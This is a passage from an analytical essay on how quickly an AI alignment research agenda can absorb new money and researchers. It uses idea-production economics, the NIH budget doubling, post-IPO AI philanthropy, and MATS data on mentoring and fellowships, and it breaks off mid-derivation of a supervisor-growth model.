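# How Fast an AI Alignment Research Agenda Can Absorb New Money and People

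## What it means for a research agenda to absorb money and people

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. Researchers pursue it through many separate agendas, each with its own methods and goals. An agenda's absorptive capacity is the largest amount of new money and people it can take on in a given period while the extra spending still yields worthwhile research. Absorptive capacity matters to funders because they may want to move most of their resources to a single agenda at short notice.

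Suppose fifty people work on an agenda, new results favour it over its rivals, and its funders raise its budget tenfold, from $20 million a year to $200 million (the figures are invented). Growing in proportion would mean employing five hundred people, but only ten of the fifty have the experience to choose problems and direct other people's work, and each of them can train only four newcomers at once. Forty people can therefore start in the first year, bringing the group to ninety, and the funders have no obvious use for most of the new money. The ten also do less research of their own because they are teaching, so the agenda may well produce less that year than it did before the increase.

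### Agendas, spread bets and concentration

Research agendas differ widely, as three examples show. Pragmatic interpretability, as the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes it, applies light tools for reading and altering a model's internal activity to concrete problems such as detecting a hidden goal, and abandons the goal of reverse-engineering the whole model. AI control develops safeguards that let people get useful work out of an AI system even if the system is trying to evade those safeguards. Scalable oversight looks for ways to help people judge work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided, often with help from other AI systems. The boundaries between agendas are rough. The review's compilers say they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry, and a single organisation often works on several agendas at once.

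The main reason to fund several of these agendas is that nobody yet knows which will work on systems much more capable than today's. *How to turn money into AI safety*, an older forum essay, compares grantmaking to a stock portfolio, because a funder can hold many risky projects as long as they do not all fail for the same reason. Spreading the money also keeps some experienced people working on each agenda, so it can grow from that group if results later favour it. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up, similarly hedges against uncertainty about when transformative AI might arrive. Most of its AI teams plan for a range of dates, while one plans only for the next few years.

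Concentration means moving most of a field's money and people to one agenda after evidence has come to favour it. If an agenda goes from a long shot to the one most likely to succeed, a dollar spent on its rivals achieves less than before. But the evidence may mislead, since a method that works on current models can fail on stronger ones, and a field that has dropped everything else then has little to fall back on. Waiting for better evidence reduces that risk but leaves less time to grow. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the chosen agenda can grow once funders decide, so a plan to spread resources first and concentrate them later depends on a guess about absorptive capacity, even if unstated.

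A large group may also be unable to work on a single agenda. The essay's author thinks that one leader's vision suits engineering, where a problem breaks into parts that must fit together, but suits open-ended research poorly, and that AI safety had not reached the engineering stage. By that reasoning, an agenda is ready for five hundred people only when its remaining problems divide into pieces that separate teams can finish on their own. Good early results alone do not show that an agenda has reached that point.

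### A limit on the rate of growth

Absorptive capacity is the rate at which an agenda can grow without much waste. An agenda might be able to grow from fifty people to five hundred over ten years but not in one, because each group of new people has to learn the work before they can teach the next. Economists call the extra cost of changing the size of an activity quickly instead of slowly an adjustment cost. Funders overlook this cost if they ask only how large an agenda could usefully become.

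More exactly, let *R(x)* be the research that eventually results from giving an agenda *x* dollars of new resources during one year. Absorptive capacity is the largest *x* at which the last dollar still adds at least *b* to *R*, where *b* is the least research the funder will accept for a dollar. *R* includes research done after that year, because stopping the count at the end of the year would make almost any hiring look like a loss. The funder chooses *b*. A funder who expects transformative AI within three years and has no better use for the money can reasonably set *b* low, which gives the same agenda a larger capacity. Two funders can therefore agree on every fact about an agenda and still disagree about how much it can absorb.

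"Absorptive capacity" has a better-known meaning in management research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term in 1990 for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially, and they argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Here it means a research agenda's capacity to take in money and people. The two ideas are related, because a group that already understands a problem well can probably put newcomers to use sooner.

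Development economists define a country's absorptive capacity as the amount of aid or investment it can put to productive use before shortages of administrators, skilled workers or infrastructure pull the returns down too far. Nearly the same definition works for a research agenda, but the returns are harder to measure. A donor can count the kilometres of road a grant paid for and estimate their value, while the value of an alignment result may stay unclear for years.

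### Money spent, people hired, research produced

People who discuss whether a field is "funding-constrained" often fail to distinguish how much money it spends, how many people it hires and how much research it produces, though each can rise without the others.

Spending can rise without new people. A group can pay higher salaries, rent offices or buy more compute, the processing power that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. *How to turn money into AI safety* says that organisations can spend faster on goods and services that a funder can easily check than on new staff. It still expects researchers to give far more value per dollar than a bigger facilities budget, though it says this might change if demand for compute grew sharply. Published totals usually show what funders have committed, which grantees may take years to spend. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling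 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), for instance, a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, covers three years.

Headcount can rise while research output stays flat or falls, because trainees take up supervisors' time. A trainee is a newcomer who cannot yet work independently, and a supervisor is an experienced researcher who can choose problems and direct less experienced people. Ramp-up time is the period between a person's hiring and the point at which they contribute more than they take away from others' work. During a fast expansion, a large share of the staff is still ramping up, and supervisors, who would otherwise be the group's most productive members, spend time training the newcomers.

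Absorptive capacity concerns how much research gets produced, which is harder to observe than money or people. Coefficient Giving treats its dollar totals as a proxy for finding good opportunities, and says it puts impact first when the two conflict. Still, most of the available evidence on how fast the field is growing consists of counts of dollars and people, which are only a sign of what people are attempting.

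### Why the question is now practical

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count from September 2025, estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, or 1,100 in all. Its author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. These rough figures are based on a list of known organisations, and the author acknowledged in the comments that some groups were missing from it. The true total is probably higher, but the field would still be small unless the total were several times higher.

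At five hundred people, the agenda in the opening case would be five-sixths the size of the whole technical AI safety field in 2025. Reaching that size would mean taking researchers from most other agendas, hiring a great many people from outside the field, or both. Technical headcount doubled in three years, and at that pace an agenda of fifty would need about ten years to reach five hundred. One agenda could grow faster than that, because it can take people from other agendas and because the past pace reflects the money and hiring of those years. Still, a funder who expects a tenfold expansion in a year or two is counting on much faster growth than the field as a whole has achieved.

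Money has been growing much faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training new people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, about six times the 2024 figure, with $352 million in August alone. Its recent grants include $160 million for a single new organisation. It is hurrying partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes a dollar today worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

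It is also preparing for other donors. The staff and founders of the leading AI companies hold very valuable shares, and stock market listings let them sell those shares or give them away. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier estimated at least $37 billion a year. Both projections are rough, but if one per cent of Berger's figure went to alignment research, that would be more than Coefficient Giving committed to its entire AI safety portfolio in 2025.

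One of the two listings has now happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, in an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. It had already put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a programme in which the company matches their donations of stock at up to three shares for one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

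All of this is stock, and its price has swung sharply since. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. By TechCrunch's method, the same pool of shares would have been worth about $121 billion at the low and $200 billion at the record. Stan concluded before the listing that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on those companies' valuations. An organisation that hires for several years ahead cannot easily plan around a donor whose wealth can change by two-thirds in about a week.

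Little of the money can move yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to hold most of theirs until November 2027. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. No one has earmarked these sums for alignment, either. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to specific populations and help for workers whom AI displaces, and notes that the company's safety research mostly takes place in-house. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its listing after a private funding round drew less interest from investors than it had hoped.

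Large new donors could appear from about the middle of 2027, though the amounts they might give are slightly less certain than the date. Kumar Garg warned in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". His organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, matches funders with scientific projects.

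### What could be the limit

If money stops being scarce, some other input will limit how fast an agenda can grow, and supervision is the obvious candidate. New hires who have not yet proved themselves need someone trusted and knowledgeable close by, and the essay on turning money into AI safety gives this as the reason why neither research groups nor funders can expand at will. Managers may also run short, because somebody has to recruit the newcomers, divide the problem among teams and notice when two of them are running the same experiment. Grantmakers, who find, judge and oversee projects on a funder's behalf, can be another limit. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main thing that keeps it from doing more, even after it cut steps from its approval process. Money helps directly with compute, up to a point, but experiments on the most capable models also require access that only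 the frontier developers, the companies that build those models, can grant.

An agenda needs all four at once, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. In the opening case, the ten supervisors could spend much of the extra $180 million on compute within months, but they would then have more experimental results than they had time to read.

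## Why research output grows more slowly than spending

Even if an agenda had all the supervisors, managers, grantmakers and compute it needed, ten times the money would probably buy less than ten times the research. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly to explain economic growth. Their main tool is the idea production function, an equation that relates the number of new ideas in a period to the number of people looking for them and the ideas those people already have.

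### The idea production function

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a version that economists have since applied to medicine, farming and computer chips:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

*A* is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is roughly the number of new ideas per year. *L* is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall level of productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much output rises when more people work at the same time, and φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones.

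If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. A λ below 1 means that output per researcher falls as the group grows. This is called the duplication effect, or "stepping on toes". For example, when three teams race to the same result, the two that finish late make it more trustworthy by reaching it independently, but they add much less than if each had worked on a separate problem.

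If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the rest take more work. Earlier growth models set both exponents to 1, which implies that an economy with more researchers grows faster forever. Jones argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development (R&D) roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. Yet income per person grew by 1.95% a year over about the same period, only slightly faster than the 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929.

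When the agenda grows from fifty people to five hundred, its stock of ideas and δ are initially unchanged, so both cancel in the equation's ratio of new to old annual output, which is 10^λ. If λ is 0.5, the larger group produces about 3.2 times as many ideas a year, and each researcher produces about a third as much as before. If λ is 0.75, the group produces about 5.6 times as many.

The last person hired adds λ times as much output as the average person, where λ is less than 1. A funder who expects the next hire to match the agenda's average output per person will therefore be too optimistic.

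The exponent λ also determines how strongly absorptive capacity depends on the funder's standards. Suppose a funder halves *b*, the least research it will accept for a dollar, and each dollar still hires the same amount of labour. If λ is 0.5, the agenda can now spend four times as much before the last dollar falls below the standard. If λ is 0.75, it can spend sixteen times as much. The multiple is 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − λ). Two funders with modestly different estimates of λ can therefore reach very different views of how much money the agenda can use.

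Over several years, φ matters too. If the stock of ideas doubles and φ is 0.5, the same group finds new ideas about 1.4 times as fast. If φ is −1, it finds them half as fast. A national economy takes decades to double its stock of ideas, but a small agenda might do so in a year or two, so its earlier work can noticeably speed up or slow down new research within one funding cycle.

### Estimates of λ

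Estimating λ requires a measure of ideas and a measure of effort that vary independently enough to tell λ and φ apart. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used several kinds of data and found that λ mostly could not be estimated with any precision.

One study of the United States as a whole used 67 annual productivity figures, from 1948 to 2014, and measured research effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Its best estimate of λ, the exponent on research effort, was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. That range covers strong duplication, no duplication and increasing returns, and the study could not rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. The estimate is imprecise because effort and productivity rose together almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.974. As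 a result, the 67 figures carry about as much information as three independent ones for separating the exponent on effort from the exponent on productivity.

The result was sharper for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Progress meant a fall in the computing needed to play at a given strength, and effort meant the number of tests run per day on the project's shared testing platform. The estimated λ was 0.39 (standard error 0.08), which is evidence of strong diminishing returns. But contributors may run more tests when they have a promising idea, which would distort the estimate, and the number of tests reflects computer time rather than the number of people working.

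Stockfish also shows why λ alone can mislead over longer periods. Its φ was about 0.52, so improvements helped produce further improvements. On these estimates, ten times the testing would at first make progress about 2.5 times as fast. If the project kept up that much testing for long enough, the program would end up about 6.7 times as efficient as it otherwise would have. The same long-run calculation for American productivity gives only about 1.8 times, because new ideas there seem to have become much harder to find.

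Erdil and colleagues also looked at four areas of software research, including computer vision and linear programming. Their central estimates of λ ranged from 1.26 to 2.14, which would mean increasing returns, but the 90% interval for computer vision ran from 0.29 to 6.02, and the others were at least as wide. They had only one overall figure for progress in each area, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions they began with.

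Older studies mostly found lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of the exponent on research input from 0.10 to 0.85, most below 0.5. Many of these studies measure output by counting patents, and changes in the law can alter those counts without any change in what researchers discover. The table below shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a tenfold expansion.

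| Value of λ | Where the value comes from | Output of ten times the researchers | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest figure in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 1.3 times | 13% of before |
| 0.39 | Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues | 2.5 times | 25% |
| 0.50 | Illustration | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 0.75 | Illustration | 5.6 times | 56% |
| 0.85 | Highest figure in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 7.1 times | 71% |
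| 1.33 | American productivity, Erdil and colleagues | 21 times | 214% |

None of these figures comes from alignment research, which has no agreed measure of output to put in the equation. A funder planning an expansion could reasonably use values between about 0.2 and 0.8, but any single value would be a guess.

### The extra cost of speed

In Jones's equation, five hundred researchers are equally productive whether they were hired over ten years or all in the last month. Real groups incur an adjustment cost when they grow quickly, and that cost rises more than proportionally with their growth rate.

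Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, called this pattern "time compression diseconomies", meaning that squeezing the same total effort into less time yields a smaller result. They argued that firms keep an advantage over their rivals because a firm cannot buy some of its most important resources and has to build them up over time. A research group's shared knowledge of which methods work and which results to distrust is a resource of that kind.

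Economists often assume that the adjustment cost of adding people in a year is proportional to the square of the number added. Under that assumption, an agenda that adds 450 people in one year has ten times the adjustment costs of one that adds 45 a year for ten years. Spreading the 450 over three years instead of one cuts the cost by two-thirds. The square is used for convenience, but *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) cites several studies that found adjustment costs in R&D to be large compared with those of other investment. The paper gives the example that building five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one.

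Slow, steady growth keeps adjustment costs down, but research that arrives late may be worth less, and a funder with a deadline has to weigh the two. Freeman and Van Reenen were considering a research system that should stay larger permanently, whereas a funder who expects transformative AI within three years gets nothing from a cheaper ten-year plan. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes the better choice, even in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, their Issues in Science and Technology article warning against surges.

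A research project can spend more to finish sooner by trying many approaches at once instead of one after another. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) modelled a project with many possible technical approaches, each with a small chance of success, and compared the cost and expected duration of different schedules. Suppose, as an invented example of this tradeoff, that each approach takes a year, costs $1 million and has an independent one-in-ten chance of working.

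- A funder who tries one approach a year expects to wait ten years and spend $10 million.
- With ten approaches a year, the chance that at least one works in any given year is 65%. The funder expects to wait about a year and a half and spend about $15 million.
- With fifty approaches a year, the expected wait is almost exactly one year and the expected cost is about $50 million.

Trying ten approaches in parallel instead of one finishes the project more than six times as fast for about 50% more money. Going from ten to fifty saves about six more months and costs another $35 million. A concentrated agenda can therefore use parallel teams well as long as it has distinct approaches to give them. Returns fall much sooner if the fifty teams are working on minor variations of the same ten ideas, because variations of the same idea tend to fail together.

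The size of the trade-off between speed and cost varies from project to project. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied 29 product innovations to find what determines the elasticity of cost with respect to time, meaning the percentage change in cost that goes with a one per cent change in duration. A faster schedule can be cheaper where fixed costs are large, because a slow project has to pay its staff and keep its equipment for longer. That seems less likely when a project mainly needs more staff and the recruits do not yet know the field.

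### Money that raises pay instead of effort

In Jones's equation, *L* is the number of researchers, but a funder controls dollars. If the number of qualified people can grow only slowly, employers with more money bid against each other for the same people, so pay rises and budgets grow faster than the workforce.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined whether American government research spending raises researchers' pay. Salaries make up most R&D spending, so a rise in pay absorbs a lot of money. He compared government R&D spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large regular survey of American households. Wages rose significantly when spending rose, particularly in defence-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account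 of the study, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay rises. This makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50% too high because they leave out wage increases. Pay also rose at companies that received no government money. Those companies had to pay more for the same staff, so public spending partly displaced private research.

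Higher pay and the duplication effect compound each other. If a tenfold budget raises the cost of each researcher by half, the agenda can employ about 6.7 times as many people instead of ten times as many. Its output then grows by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 3.2 if λ is 0.5, and about 4.1 instead of 5.6 if λ is 0.75.

How strongly this applies to alignment depends on where the new people come from. Frontier developers already compete for many of the same researchers, and people who can direct a research programme are scarce, so their pay could rise quickly. Junior applicants are less scarce, and in the long run higher pay should draw more people into the field. Goolsbee was concerned with total research, which doesn't grow when a pay rise moves a physicist from one employer to another. But a funder who wants to concentrate researchers on one agenda may find higher pay a good way to move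 them from others. The funder should still expect to pay more for the staff of the agendas it keeps as a fallback.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The expansion of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of basic biological research, combined most of these effects. In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and the Bush administration completed the doubling in 2003. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion.

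Freeman and Van Reenen estimated that the doubling of the NIH budget was a real increase of 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, but 66% after adjusting for the prices that biomedical researchers pay. In the decade before 1998, the budget had grown by only 40% after adjusting for consumer prices. The gap between the 76% and 66% figures fits Goolsbee's account, but it does not prove that the doubling caused research prices to rise.

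Scientists responded quickly to the larger NIH budget. Between 1997 and 2003, submissions for new R01 grants, the standard NIH award to an individual scientist's laboratory, rose from 14,814 to 18,738. The NIH made 30% more of these awards, so the success rate stayed at about 24%. The average award grew by 59% before inflation, from about $217,000 to $345,000, so most of the new money went into larger grants. The NIH had no shortage of proposals to fund, but proposals take much less work to produce than research, so a funder learns little about the quality of the extra research from seeing applications keep pace with the budget.

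Far less of the increase reached new laboratory heads. The number of first-time grant winners rose 11%, from 1,545 in 1998 to 1,720 in 2003, while their success rate fell from 22.7% to 20.5%. Laboratories mostly grew by taking on more postdocs, researchers who work under a senior scientist for some years after finishing a doctorate. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs rose quickly during the doubling while the number of laboratory heads barely changed. The gap is smaller in wider counts, in which postdocs in the biological sciences rose 18% and senior life-science faculty rose 13%.

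Much of the increase in postdocs came from people born abroad, and about half of them had earned their doctorates outside the United States. American biology could add staff quickly partly because other countries had already spent years training them. A young alignment agenda has no comparable pool of people with doctorates in its subject.

Evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget produced more science is weak. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing after 1999, but with no obvious acceleration. Biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles either, although their share of the nation's basic research budget had grown. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren of grant applicants from 1980 to 2000, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, two groups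 that should be alike in most other ways. Winning had only a small effect on research output, though a larger one for younger scientists. This bears directly on absorptive capacity because it measures the effect of grants that barely qualified for funding. But rejected applicants can often find money elsewhere, so the study may understate the overall effect of research funding.

Nobody knows what American biology would have produced without the doubling of the NIH budget, and article counts don't measure quality. With 66% more real resources, Jones's equation predicts 29% more output if λ is 0.5 and 11% more if λ is 0.2. Either gain would come later than the money and be spread over several years, because experiments take time. A steady line of publications therefore cannot distinguish moderate from severe diminishing returns. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude only that the data fit the view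 that the NIH got less science from a rapid increase than it would have got from a gradual one.

The harm done when growth ended is much easier to see. The NIH budget rose by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stopped rising. From 2004 to 2007 it fell 6.6% after adjusting for consumer prices, or 10.9% by the research price index. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut the number of new R01 awards by 20%, while submissions climbed to 22,150 and the success rate fell to 16.3%. Scientists who feared closing their laboratories wrote more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals. By 2007 the average winner had needed about two submissions to get a new award, and 28% of winners succeeded with their original proposal, down from 51% in 2003.

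When an agenda stops growing, its hiring falls sharply even if nobody cuts the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model that economists use for investment in machinery, in which hiring has to cover departures plus any growth. For example, an agenda of fifty people that loses a tenth of its staff each year must hire 455 people to reach five hundred in a single year. If it then stops growing, it needs only fifty hires the following year to replace those who leave. Training programmes, and newcomers who chose the field during the boom, then face a job market that has shrunk by nearly nine-tenths, although the agenda still has five hundred people.

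At the NIH this burden fell mainly on young scientists. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research positions. This decline began before the NIH budget doubled. The ratio of postdocs to tenured life-science faculty had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, and the doubling added more people competing for jobs. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 grant had also been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005.

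One proposal is for each grant to include an extra payment that universities hold in reserve to support researchers when spending levels off. This would suit alignment funders at least as well as other research funders, since much of alignment funders' expected money depends on the share prices of a few AI companies.

### Small and young agendas

The NIH supported thousands of laboratories in long-established fields, and most estimates of λ come from whole economies or industries. An alignment agenda of fifty people may differ because it may lack shared software, standard tests or a second team to check the first one's results. Once someone has built a good tool, five hundred people can use it as easily as fifty, and a larger group can also let people specialise. These gains could make λ greater than 1 for a while, so that output grows faster than headcount.

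Dierickx and Cool describe a related advantage, "asset mass efficiencies", in which a large existing stock makes further additions easier. This corresponds to a positive φ in Jones's equation. It would help an agenda that has just had a breakthrough, since its researchers would have new results to build on and few people would have tried the obvious next steps.

There is little direct evidence for increasing returns. Most of it comes from Erdil and colleagues' estimates for software fields, which have central values above 1 but ranges that extend far below it. Returns are also hard to measure in young fields, because the number of people in a new field can multiply several times while the wider pool of researchers it draws on barely grows, so the estimate depends heavily on which group is counted. An agenda that seems to grow more productive as it expands may be benefiting from work its new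 members did elsewhere.

If increasing returns exist, a small trial grant can mislead a funder about how much money an agenda can absorb. An agenda that needs $5 million of shared tools before its other work becomes productive will show a poor return on its first $1 million. The funder may then decide that the agenda has no room for more money when it has had too little.

Even if an agenda had increasing returns to size, fast growth would still take up experienced researchers' time, because the people who build the shared tools would also have to train the newcomers.

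## Supervisors, trainees and researchers from other fields

Newcomers to a research agenda can usually program or prove theorems already, but they often lack judgement about which experiments are worth running, when a surprising result is just a bug, and when to give up on an idea. People mostly learn this by working on a real problem while someone experienced reads their results and argues with them about what to do next.

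Supervising trainees takes a lot of time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, takes on trainees through MATS, a programme that places newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. According to MATS, each trainee at ARC meets their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. At three hours each, three trainees take nine hours of a supervisor's week and ten take thirty, not counting time spent reading drafts, checking code and answering messages. A supervisor with ten trainees would have almost no time left for their own research, which keeps their judgement up to date.

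### What hiring managers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees worked at AI companies, safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and foundations, and most of them had founded an organisation or led a team or programme. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. Most interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs come from fewer people.

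The report describes a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise. Each can guide only a few juniors well, even where the organisation has money to hire more. Organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction.

A bad hire wastes scarce supervision, so managers want strong evidence about a candidate. They rely most on having worked with the person, or on the word of a colleague whose judgement they know, and much less on credentials, interviews or publications. One complaint in the report is that "every professor says their students are brilliant". This makes fast growth harder even with a bigger budget, because an agenda's fifty members can vouch only for people they have worked with, and a grant doesn't increase the number of those people.

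Organisations currently most want the people MATS calls "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an agenda that someone else has set. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years, partly because they expected AI systems to do more of the routine experimental work. To keep growing, an agenda needs some of its recruits to develop the judgement to set research directions, because otherwise each new Iterator takes up a supervisor's time without ever becoming one.

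Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Outside funders can do little about those rules.

MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. MATS does not state how many of the 23 reported a shortage of supervisors or how many more trainees each organisation could have taken. It also chose the organisations, and because it raises money for a training programme, it has a reason to emphasise problems that training can solve. But MATS mostly supplies junior researchers, so a shortage of supervisors is an awkward finding for it, which makes the finding somewhat more believable. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition's predictions had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, though the predictions seemed to have been right in direction.

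*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, reached a similar conclusion, that there are plenty of young technical researchers and too few senior people to mentor them. The review is only partly independent evidence, because its author had been around the field for four months and acknowledges relying heavily on material from MATS.

### How many people the fellowships train

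Most newcomers now enter technical AI safety through fellowships, in which they work on a project under a mentor for a few months. The review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026, about twice the 1,100 people in the whole field in September 2025. The estimate covers programmes of very different lengths and intensity, and may count someone twice if they do two fellowships in a year.

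Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to then-unpublished research by the review's author. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. It made about 120 offers, or about one for every eighteen applicants, and put 63 more applicants on a waiting list. The MATS figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data whose author seems to have used an AI system to produce much of it.

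Mentoring programmes can add places quickly. MATS (2026) has started an autumn fellowship and now runs three fellowships a year. SPAR has grown fivefold since the fieldbuilding organisation Kairos took it over, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 trainees in a single round. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026 and had designed its programmes so that each extra participant costs little.

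It is less clear how many fellows stay in the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS puts retention at 80% for people who finished the programme before 2025, and says that 10% founded AI safety organisations or teams. Chris Clay's summary of several other programmes also gives about 80%, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Clay himself gave reasons to distrust the number. MATS is among the most prestigious programmes and probably places its fellows better than most. Retention is likely to be lower at short or remote programmes. According to an unofficial copy of *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, more than 40% of the first group later joined Anthropic full-time.

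These retention rates come from years when the programmes were much smaller. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 people in one year, more than it employed in total in September 2025. Employers who hire only people able to work with little supervision are unlikely to create that many jobs. Many of the 2026 fellows will probably take a second fellowship, find other work or keep applying for jobs, much as postdocs in American biology accumulated when laboratories trained more of them than universities could hire.

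### Selection or supervision

Some evidence suggests that supervision is not what limits the fellowships. The review's author found that many technical fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If mentors' time were the only limit, these fellowships should be able to fill every place from the thousands of applicants they reject. At least a few policy fellowships also left places empty, and the author thinks they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. Either there are too few good applicants or programmes cannot recognise them, and in both cases extra supervisors would not help much.

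One reply is that scarce supervision can leave places empty. Suppose a programme has money and office space for forty trainees, and a mentor has agreed to take two of them. If none of the applicants could make progress on an hour or two of guidance a week, the mentor may take nobody. The programme then reports two unfilled places, although a mentor with ten free hours a week might have accepted several of the applicants. The bar for entry depends partly on how much help a mentor can give, so the number of empty places does not show whether a programme is short of suitable applicants or of supervision.

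Not all organisations have empty places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* starts from the observation that far more people apply than organisations can take. In summer 2026 MATS had 63 people on its waiting list. With room for them all, it could have grown by about half without reconsidering anyone it had rejected.

The case for selection is stronger if programmes are bad at telling applicants apart. In the MATS data, everything in an application explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings across three groups of fellows. MATS has therefore probably turned away people who would have done as well as some of those it accepted.

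Mentors rate only the fellows MATS accepts, who resemble one another more than the applicants do, so any test looks less predictive than it is. Mentors also seem to rate a fellow's separate skills from one overall impression. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four groups, even after MATS changed how it reviewed applications, so a better review process may not raise the quality of fellows much.

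Teichman's interviewees disagreed about how to select people better. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many candidates but leave little time for research. But organisations said that the existing three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently. Four weeks may be enough to find someone who can run experiments under direction, but finding a future supervisor takes much longer.

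A programme with empty places could test whether selection or supervision limits its growth by offering those places to the applicants who narrowly missed out. It could then compare these fellows with the others on their mentors' ratings and the hours of mentoring they received. If the extra fellows did as well with the same hours, selection was the limit and the programme could expand at once, but if they needed twice the hours, supervision was the limit.

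### How fast supervisors can multiply

Where supervision is the limit, an agenda can grow only about as fast as its supervisors multiply. A simple model gives the rate. Let *S(t)* be the number of supervisors at time *t*. Each trains *m* people at once, and each round of training lasts *T* years, so together they start *m·S/T* new trainees a year. A share *p* of trainees become supervisors *D* years after starting, and a share *q* of supervisors leave each year. Then:

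dS/dt = (m·p/T) · S(t − D) − q · S(t)

The first term uses *S(t − D)* because the people who become supervisors today started training *D* years ago, when there were fewer supervisors to train them. If the number of supervisors grows at a steady rate *g*, dividing both sides by *S(t)* gives:

g = (m·p/T) · e^(−gD) − q

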